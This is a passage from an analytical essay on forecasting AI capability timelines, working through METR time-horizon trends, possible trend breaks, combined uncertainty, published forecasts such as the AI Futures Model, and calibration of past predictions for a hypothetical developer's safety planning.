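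Their appendix adds human researchers to the equation. Algorithmic progress then depends on a weighted average of the growth in experimental compute and in labour. If both grow at similar rates, the original result still holds. It fails if AI makes the effective supply of labour grow much faster than the supply of chips, which Cotra believes is happening.

Recent data on computing power fit the model poorly. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, this growth rate has halved. Applied directly to chip sales, the model would predict that horizon growth had halved too, but horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before.

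Worldwide chip sales are a rough measure of the computing power that one company uses for research. The total stock of chips responds slowly to a change in sales, and the largest companies may have taken a growing share. METR's assessment also found that Anthropic's models were improving faster even though their training compute was not growing faster. A strict link between computing power and time horizons therefore looks unlikely, though Tadepalli suggests that an increase in experimental compute could explain part of the faster improvement. Developer A should include a compute slowdown as a possibility without making it the central forecast.

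### Putting a break into the forecast

To include a possible break, a forecaster needs its probability, its date and the new pace. Let X be the wait in months if nothing changes, b the number of months until the break, and m the new pace as a multiple of the old one. If the event would come after the break, the new wait is

b + (X − b)/m

Suppose Developer A is forecasting when the 50% horizon will reach a work-year. It starts from 40 hours on November 20, 2026, and a doubling time of 3.6 months, so X is about 20.3 months. It then considers three possibilities:

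| Possibility | Probability | Date of the break | New pace | Central date for a work-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No break | 50% | None | Unchanged | July 2028 |
| AI speeds up research | 30% | March 2027 | 1.9 times as fast | December 2027 |
| Computing power slows | 20% | January 2028 | Half as fast | February 2029 |

The probabilities are judgements. Epoch AI found one clear break in about four years of data, so history alone suggests roughly a 25% chance of a break in any given year. Developer A puts the chance of an early speed-up at 30% because METR's assessment is a reason to think one is more likely than usual, although neither Google DeepMind's figures nor METR's own time horizons show one yet.

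These central dates leave out uncertainty about the present horizon and doubling time. Developer A adds it by letting X vary. It assumes that the logarithm of X follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives X a 90% range of about 10.5 to 39 months. Applying the formula to each value of X and weighting the results by the three probabilities produces a new distribution:

| Result | Ignoring breaks | Including breaks |
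| --- | --- | --- |
| 5th percentile | October 2027 | August 2027 |
| Median | July 2028 | May 2028 |
| 95th percentile | February 2030 | August 2030 |
| Chance within twelve months | 9% | 20% |

The median moves by only two months because the possible slowdown partly cancels the possible speed-up. But the chance of the event within a year more than doubles, because the slowdown doesn't begin until the year is over and so can't offset the speed-up. Averaging the two scenarios into a single doubling time would hide this increase.

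The chance of reaching a work-year within twelve months depends heavily on the 30% probability given to "AI speeds up research". Each ten percentage points moved to that scenario from "no break" adds about 3.5 points to the chance. Raising the scenario's probability to 60% would therefore bring the chance to about 30%. Developer A should publish the result for several probabilities, and could also replace the fixed break dates with a range.

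A speed-up that feeds on itself needs a different calculation because the pace keeps increasing. If each doubling from March 2027 takes 20% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a work-year after about 13 months, almost the same as with a sudden 1.9-fold speed-up. But it reaches 125 work-years after 17 months, compared with 26 months for the sudden speed-up. Developer A can therefore assume a sudden speed-up for its own target, but not for a much more distant one.

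Developer A also can't count on noticing the break in time to revise its forecast. If progress sped up 1.9-fold in March 2027, the horizon would grow about 4.3-fold by July, compared with 2.2-fold at the old pace. That twofold difference is about as large as the uncertainty in METR's estimates, whose confidence intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction. In July, one month before the 5th percentile of its forecast, the company might still be unsure whether the pace had changed.

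## Combining the sources into one distribution of dates

Developer A now has a plausible range for each input to its forecast. It can calculate a date for each combination of values, weight that date by the combination's probability, then sort the dates and read off the percentiles. This shows the uncertainty that a single date, calculated from the best estimate of every input, would hide. It also avoids exaggerating the uncertainty by using the worst value of every input, since the errors are unlikely to all shift the date in the same direction.

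### A combination to check by hand

Suppose Developer A wants to know when a model could complete a certain harmful project unaided in the real world with a 50% success rate. It guesses that the project would take a skilled person a work-month. The frontier's 40-hour test horizon is 2.1 doublings short of that. An 18-fold gap between tests and real work adds 4.2 doublings. If the true test horizon is 40% below the measured one, that adds another 0.7, for a total of seven.

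The company might need only four doublings if the measured horizon is right and the gap is a little under fourfold. It might need ten if the project is eight times longer than it guessed. It gives these three possibilities probabilities of 25% (four), 50% (seven) and 25% (ten). It gives doubling times of 3.6, 5 and 7 months the same weights, and assumes that the number of doublings and the doubling time are independent. Multiplying them gives nine possible waits:

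| Doublings needed | 3.6 months each | 5 months each | 7 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 14.4 months (1/16) | 20 months (2/16) | 28 months (1/16) |
| 7 | 25.2 months (2/16) | 35 months (4/16) | 49 months (2/16) |
| 10 | 36 months (1/16) | 50 months (2/16) | 70 months (1/16) |

The shortest wait has a probability of 6% and the two shortest together have 19%, so the 10th percentile is the second shortest, 20 months. Continuing to add probabilities in order of length gives a median of 35 months and a 90th percentile of 50 months. Counted from METR's update of November 20, 2026, these waits end in July 2028, October 2029 and January 2031.

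Developer A can measure how much each input contributes to the spread by letting it vary while holding the other at its central value. It can then add the possible breaks from its earlier forecast: a 30% chance that progress becomes 1.9 times as fast in March 2027, and a 20% chance that it becomes half as fast in January 2028. The first would shorten a 35-month wait to 20 months, and the second would lengthen it to 56.

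| What varies | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling time only | 25 months | 35 months | 49 months | 8.5 months |
| Number of doublings only | 20 months | 35 months | 50 months | 10.6 months |
| Both | 20 months | 35 months | 50 months | 14.1 months |
| Both, with possible breaks | 15 months | 28 months | 58 months | 21.0 months |

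The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is more informative here than the percentiles. Because there are so few possible values, letting the doubling time vary as well as the number of doublings doesn't change the 10th or 90th percentile, even though the waits are clearly more spread out. A tiny change in the weights would also be enough to move the new median from 28 months to 35, the next possible wait, because waits of up to 28 months have a combined probability of only 50.6%.

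Possible breaks in the trend add the most uncertainty. They more than double the variance (the square of the standard deviation), mainly because a slowdown makes the longest waits even longer. The number of doublings adds more uncertainty than the doubling time, so Developer A would learn more from studying how hard the harmful project is, and how test results relate to real work, than from refining the trend line.

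Assuming independence makes the range too narrow if the errors tend to push the date in the same direction, as errors in the starting horizon and the trend often do. If four doublings always came with the fastest pace and ten with the slowest, the range without breaks would run from 14 to 70 months instead of 20 to 50.

### Simulating many histories

With dozens of inputs, forecasters can't list every combination, so they draw values at random and simulate the results. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this for milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, using a range for each of its 33 parameters.

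Each simulation starts by drawing a value for every parameter. Computing power and the number of human researchers then grow along set paths. The model multiplies training compute by the efficiency of algorithms to get "effective compute", which determines how much of the coding AI can automate and how good its research taste is, meaning its ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them. Better coding and taste speed up the search for better algorithms, which raises effective compute again. The forecast probability of reaching a milestone by a given date is the share of simulations that reach it by then.

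The hardest part is deciding how much effective compute a milestone requires. The estimate for the Automated Coder originally relied on METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised those inputs in April. Daniel Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. His median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Under steady growth, the lower horizon requirement alone would account for about six months of that shift.

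The authors were uneasy about this method because they didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Each author chose their own weights for the three methods, and they favoured uplift.

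A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 × log2(19/1) = 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The full model typically requires an uplift of 32, but using that figure would add less than four months. This is an advantage over time horizons, where plausible targets can differ by years. Uncertainty about the present uplift matters more. If it were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, the wait would be 44 months.

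The authors then adjust the results by judgement. In August, the model with Brendan Halstead's parameters gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident, given what the model might leave out, and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

### Keeping only the histories that fit

In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic to filter their model's simulated histories. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration in progress, about 80% of it due to AI. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7). They didn't change the model or its parameter ranges, but kept only the histories that matched this figure in November 2026. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in those histories was February 2027.

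The date is early partly because AI in these histories already has good research taste. In the median case, it matched a typical human researcher by September 2026. The model also assumes that AI will keep speeding up its own development. When the forecasters also required that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later.

Very few of the original histories had progressed this quickly. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The world may happen to resemble those few histories, or the model may be wrong in a way that no choice of parameters can fix. Filtering can't distinguish these explanations because it only selects from histories that the model can produce. The forecasters looked for reasons why their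 model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. If the 80% share is right, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration implies an AI contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6. AI Futures Project acknowledges that a public chart supports the 1.9 estimate but that much less public evidence supports the 80% share and the resulting 1.7, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

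Developer A's example shows how much a forecast can change when the forecaster treats such evidence as certain. If the company keeps only the cases with a speed-up, its median wait is 20 months, with a 10th percentile of 12 and a 90th of 28. If it instead puts the chance of a speed-up at 60%, with 30% for no break and 10% for a slowdown, the median is 25 months, the 10th percentile is still 12 and the 90th is 50. Overconfidence in the speed-up would therefore remove nearly two years from the late end of the range while barely affecting the early end.

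Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027, depending on whether parameter uncertainty is included |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027, depending on past uplift |
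| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027, if better AI software can keep speeding up its own improvement |
| Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late. On the other hand, employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Overall, the authors judged that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

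### A simpler model and a later date

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reduces the 33 parameters to eight. It uses this equation for the efficiency of algorithms, S:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power help, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The automated share f follows a logistic curve that rises with effective compute, C × S.

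The model's median date for more than 99% automation is in 2032. To be cautious, Kwa assumed that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and that AI doesn't gain extra speed from superhuman research taste. The work took about 15 hours, and Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. The model is from February, nine months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Much of the uncertainty comes from how much effective compute must grow to increase automation. In Kwa's range for this parameter, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between a thousandfold and a 240 million-fold increase. The model starts with effective compute growing 13-fold a year (fivefold from algorithms and 2.6-fold from computing power). If that rate stayed constant, the increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Kwa found that this parameter and β delayed the date the most, while the other parameters had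 modest effects.

Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A stall would require several setbacks around 2030, such as slower growth in computing power and staff, no new breakthroughs, and no new way for companies to turn spending into better models.

### Comparing the published forecasts

Other forecasters also changed their dates after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may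 arrive as soon as 2027.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress. They disagreed most about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought even a chance of about 20% justified serious planning.

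Sarma and colleagues provide figures from early 2026 for surveys and public forecasting platforms. A large 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, estimates for two definitions of artificial general intelligence, including one that requires robotics, had fallen from 50 years away to about five years from 2025.

| Source | Event | Median or central date | Stated range or probability |
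| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, overall judgement | SAR | 2027 | "Likely" in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, filtered model | SAR | February 2027 | None given here |
| Lifland and colleagues, overall judgement | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Not stated | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Not stated | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Patel, essay | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | Possibly within months |
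| Patel, essay | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Plausibly in 2027 |
| Experts, in Croxton | Superintelligent AI | Not stated | Possibly as soon as 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any expert | Before 2029 | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Same event | Not stated | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | 2040 | None given here |
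| METR, simpler model | More than 99% of AI research automated | 2032 | Most simulations by the early to mid-2030s |
| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | Artificial general intelligence, two definitions | About 2030 | None given here |
| 2023 survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | None given here |
| 2023 survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour | 2116 | None given here |

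Most of these dates can't be compared directly. Automating 99% of research still leaves some work for people, so it isn't the same event as SAR. Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation, not SAR. Even for the same milestone, Sarma and colleagues report that asking the question differently can change survey answers by 10 to 15 years.

Forecasts for broader milestones also include a step that METR didn't study. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's assessment concerns the automation of AI research. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) might still need a long time to collect data in other fields before it could outperform experts there. Someone who gives a 60% chance of SAR in 2027 and a 50% chance of AI beating experts at almost everything before 2028 is assuming that, if SAR arrives in 2027, there is an 83% chance the broader milestone follows by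 the end of that year.

The 35–65% in the table is a range of probabilities for one date, so it can't be used as a credible interval of dates. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows progress, while survey respondents may have allowed for regulation or war. A developer can use the no-slowdown forecast to plan its safeguards, but the forecast isn't a prediction of what companies and governments will do.

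### Forecasts that share evidence

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in several independent methods, including surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. However, the methods are not fully independent, which weakens this argument. The 2023 survey was independent of METR's time horizons, which METR first published in 2025, but it is now old. The forecasts from November 2026 are much more closely connected.

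*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public evidence available on August 12, 2026. Costa had set out to build a forecast but found too little usable data. The audit covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 27 source records. Of its 71 substantive quantitative findings, 52 (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme.

Costa measured this concentration by squaring each source's share of the findings and adding the results, which gave 0.542. Dividing one by this sum gives 1.85, so the evidence was as concentrated as if it had come from slightly fewer than two equally large sources. METR's 52 measurements are useful, but they share tasks, human completion times and methods of analysis, so all 52 could be wrong in the same direction if METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work.

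Costa's audit did not cover every system, so the 73% applies only to the systems it included. But the gaps are serious for anyone trying to link training compute to ability, because only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon. METR had measured none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no public estimate of training compute.

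A forecaster who joins results from METR's old and new tests without converting them may mistake part of the change in the tests for faster progress. Costa compared seven systems on both versions and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Costa estimates that METR would need to measure about 31 systems on both versions to detect a 10% difference reliably.

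A simple formula shows how much shared errors weaken agreement. Suppose k forecasts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging five independent forecasts reduces the typical error to 45% of a single forecast's. If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error falls only to 92%, so the five forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

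The latest forecasts share both evidence and methods. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest single reason for their new dates, and Patel's essay also uses it as evidence. Cotra started from the same assessment to calculate how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers. Kwa's forecast of 2032 is older than the assessment, but it comes from what METR calls a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, several of these forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

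Forecasts can also agree because the same person chose their inputs. Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for three extrapolations, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, and became somewhat more confident in August when they gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

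Developer A should therefore group the forecasts by the evidence they use before weighting them. It might treat the forecasts that rely mainly on METR's assessment as one source, with some extra weight for their different methods. It would learn more from a randomised study of researchers at another company than from a sixth forecast based on the same assessment.

### When the average falls between two peaks

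Averaging can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI research will soon speed itself up. This forecaster's median for SAR is December 2027, with a 90% range of nine months either side. Another expects hard-to-automate work and limited computing power to hold progress back, and has a median of December 2035, with a 90% range of four years either side. (Both distributions are bell curves.)

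The average of the two forecasters' medians is December 2031. But if Developer A considers them equally credible, it should assign only about a 2% chance to SAR arriving in the twelve months centred on that date. The first forecaster expects SAR long before then, and the second thinks it will probably come years later.

A better method is to average their probabilities for each date, which preserves both peaks. Even then, the median is unstable because it falls in the valley between them:

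| Weight on the faster forecast | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | May 2027 | July 2028 | December 2038 |
| 50% | May 2027 | March 2029 | January 2039 |
| 45% | May 2027 | September 2032 | March 2039 |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from one forecaster to the other delays the median by more than four years but moves the 5th percentile by less than a month. Disagreements about the median may therefore matter little to Developer A. The company should publish the whole distribution, or at least the two forecasts and their weights.

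### How wide the range should be

These two invented forecasters reasonably summarize the current disagreement about SAR. The faster one is close to the AI Futures Project's November results, and the slower one falls between Kwa's 2032 and Erdil's 2040, though neither date is for SAR. Weighting the two equally gives a 90% credible interval for SAR from about May 2027 to January 2039, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The interval spans nearly twelve years, and narrowing it would require good evidence against one of the two views.

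The disagreement between the two views accounts for about 84% of the variance. The other 16% comes from uncertainty within each view, which includes most errors in measuring today's models. Evidence about whether AI's contribution to research keeps compounding would therefore do the most to narrow the range. For example, forecasters could look for a second acceleration at Anthropic, or for the same effect at companies that started with slower progress.

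For a nearer target, such as Developer A's month-long harmful project, the range can be narrower because feedback has less time to build up. The earlier calculation with possible breaks gave an 80% range of 15 to 58 months, or February 2028 to September 2031, but it assumed that the list of possibilities was complete. Suppose the company reserves a 20% chance that its whole calculation is wrong, and thinks that in half of those cases the event would come within 15 months. The chance of the event by February 2028 then rises from 10% to 18%.

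The required success rate could matter even more. The calculation was for a model that completes the project half the time, but Developer A's inability argument fails once a model can complete it 5% of the time. On the steeper of the two curves for Claude Opus 4.6, a model reaches 5% about 4.7 doublings before it reaches 50%. Without any breaks, this would cut the median wait from 35 months to about 11. In the cases that needed only four doublings, which have a combined probability of 25%, today's best models could already succeed at least 5% of the time. Nobody has checked whether the curve holds for projects this long, so Developer A can't rely on these figures, but it also can't assume the danger is years away.

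## Checking the range against past forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast of dangerous autonomy, because the event hasn't happened. But many forecasters have also made nearer-term predictions, such as the length of task models could complete by the end of 2026. Developer A can check whether the ranges on those predictions were wide enough, and how far the forecasters later moved their dates for the distant milestones.

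### Forecasts of the time horizon

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (median), with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra withdrew the forecast as too low and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours. The latest reported horizon is GPT-6 Astra's, at a work week, or about 40 hours, which is at the top of the January range and well below the March guess. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours at the end of the year, above the January range but about half of 100 hours.

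The January median was a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. Doubling every four months from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours would have given nearly 50 hours.

METR's staff had answered a similar question in an informal poll in late 2025. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. The horizon has apparently passed both. Fitting a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to those two answers gives a median of 22 hours and about a 19% chance of passing 40, almost the same as Cotra's forecast. Only ten to twelve people answered, and they gave around a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer.

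A larger panel did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, open from April 20 to May 11, in which participants forecast the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, people with excellent track records in forecasting geopolitical questions. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Both medians are almost exactly what a seven-month doubling time would give, although the faster trend was already two years old.

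Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was surprised in the opposite direction in August 2025. At the start of that year, Greenblatt had thought very fast progress plausible, perhaps with an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Others drew similar conclusions from GPT-5. In the thread where tdo posted the result, one commenter called its 25-minute 80% horizon strong evidence against the fast curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of 2025.

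The very fast scenario was late by only about half a year, since Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, if METR's central estimate is right. Greenblatt had also given about a 25% chance to models completing month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which would need a doubling every 96 days. From GPT-5's 25 minutes to Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes, the 80% horizon doubled about every 95 days. (METR revised its tasks in between, so the match may be partly luck.)

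By 2026 Greenblatt again expected faster progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt acknowledges another error, about software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. Greenblatt had expected models' horizons on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks they are about 20 times as long.

### A wider scorecard

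Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by many groups and found that most of the errors were underestimates of progress. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome was within the stated interval or on course to be. For the other two, it was far above the interval.

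AI company leaders, however, were somewhat too optimistic, and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP or employment so far. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median answers to its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

Grades for *AI 2027* depend on the measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this figure to about 75% in July. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, based on METR's estimate for Anthropic, AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

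| Forecast made | Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | Greenblatt | 50% horizon in August 2025 | 8 hours plausible | 2h17m |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | Doubling time over two years | About 170 days | About 135 days or less |
| August 2025 or later | Todd | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% |
| Late 2025 | METR staff | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 68% above 16 hours, 29% above 32 | About 40 hours |
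| January 2026 | Cotra | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours (60% range 15 to 40) | About 40 hours |
| March 2026 | Cotra | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours |
| April to May 2026 | Expert panel | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3h6m by May, probably 4 to 9 hours now |
| 2026 | Todd | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours (range about 5 to 9) | Probably 4 to 9 hours |
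| August 2026 | AI Futures Project, most aggressive version | AI speeding up progress at least 1.7 times in November | Under 4% | About 1.7, inferred from METR's estimate |

(The 135 days uses METR's revised figure for GPT-5. The last range for the 80% horizon comes from the two curves for Opus 4.6, as nobody has published a measurement for Astra.)

### What calibration requires

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time, and 80% intervals contain the truth about four times in five. A 60% interval should miss two times in five. An outcome at the edge of Cotra's range is therefore no evidence that the range was too narrow, and Todd's two misses in five are only weak evidence. Even if Todd's ranges were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least twice about 26% of the time.

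It takes about 30 independent forecasts to have a good chance of distinguishing a forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time from one whose intervals contain it only 60% of the time. The forecasts in the table are far from independent, because most of them depended on whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. It did, so most of the forecasts were too low. If the errors of 20 forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, so a forecaster who missed all 20 might have made a single mistake.

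The outcomes are uncertain too. METR's older tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and the full title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Astra's true horizon would be below Cotra's January median if it were half the reported figure, and twice the top of the range if it were double.

The AI Futures Project's surprise in November looks more damaging, because the project had given the result less than a 4% chance. A calibrated forecaster who gives 25 independent events a 4% chance each still has a 64% chance of seeing at least one happen. But the result should reduce trust in the model if there was already reason to doubt it. Suppose someone thought the model was 80% likely to be sound, and that such a speed-up had a 30% chance if it wasn't. After seeing the speed-up, they should think the model is about 65%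 likely to be missing something. This calculation assumes the 1.7 figure is accurate, and METR was very uncertain about the evidence behind it.

A good record on short-range questions might not carry over to long-range ones. In the AI Futures Project's survey, people who expected machines to beat humans at every cognitive task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Developer A could still build its own record by forecasting a dozen varied quantities every quarter, including some that don't depend on the pace of AI research, such as how often its staff will override an agent.

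### What the revisions imply

Forecasts of distant milestones have no outcomes yet, but they do have revisions. The AI Futures authors have published theirs since *AI 2027* came out in April 2025:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
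| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Lifland's forecast moved later during 2025 by more than the dates suggest, because the superhuman coder is a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shifted to earlier dates after new models had stayed on the fast trend and coding agents had become much more popular. By November, Lifland expected research to be fully automated before the date he had given in April for automating coding alone.

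Large revisions don't show that a forecaster is careless, because good forecasters change their minds when they learn something. But a range should be wide enough to allow for the news that might arrive. For a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent over time,

variance now = average squared revision + average variance left afterwards

The averages are over everything the forecaster might learn. Suppose a forecast has a standard deviation of 36 months, and a year of evidence should reduce it to 30. The typical revision over that year should then be √(36² − 30²), or about 20 months. A forecaster who keeps moving the date by 20 months without narrowing the range is either starting with too narrow a range or overreacting to news. (Strictly, the formula applies to the average date, but the median is close enough for a rough check.)

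Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved by about 17 months in April, and his median for SAR moved by at least 12 months in November. Combined as √(17² + 12²), these revisions come to about 21 months. Developer B's whole forecast, from the earlier example, has a standard deviation of 14 months, so if B's revisions over the next year are like Kokotajlo's, they will exceed the total uncertainty in B's forecast. Developer A's first forecast has a standard deviation of about 60 months, well above 21. A's forecast for the month-long harmful project, including possible breaks, has a standard deviation of 21 months, so revisions like Kokotajlo's would account for all of its uncertainty. The project is a nearer target than SAR, so its revisions should be smaller, but A's margin is still small.

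This test is rough. It uses only two revisions by one person, for different milestones, and even a calibrated forecaster will sometimes make large revisions in a single year. It is still useful because Developer A can apply it every quarter without waiting for the dangerous event.

### Move the median or widen the range?

A run of errors in one direction justifies moving the median if the forecaster can find the cause. Todd found two causes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would continue, so Todd set many forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. Todd had also treated each percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard, when a jump from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and then made more accurate forecasts.

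Developer A has already made the first correction by giving more weight to the recent pace in its range of doubling times and including a 30% chance of a further speed-up. Moving the median again because other people's forecasts underestimated the pace would count the same evidence twice.

Even a real surprise may bear on only one part of a forecast. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. AI had supplied far more useful labour than Davidson expected, but this is weaker evidence about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will limit the gains later.

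Several corrections also went wrong. Greenblatt lowered the chance of early automation shortly before horizons grew faster than the new forecast. Lifland's median moved later, then moved back within months. Cotra's March guess may yet prove right, but the January median is currently closer. A forecaster who adjusts to the latest surprise will tend to react late, both when progress speeds up and when it slows down. Surprising test results also may not apply to real work, where Naam found much shorter horizons. Faster progress on METR's tasks should change the forecast date of rogue replication only to the extent that the two are connected.

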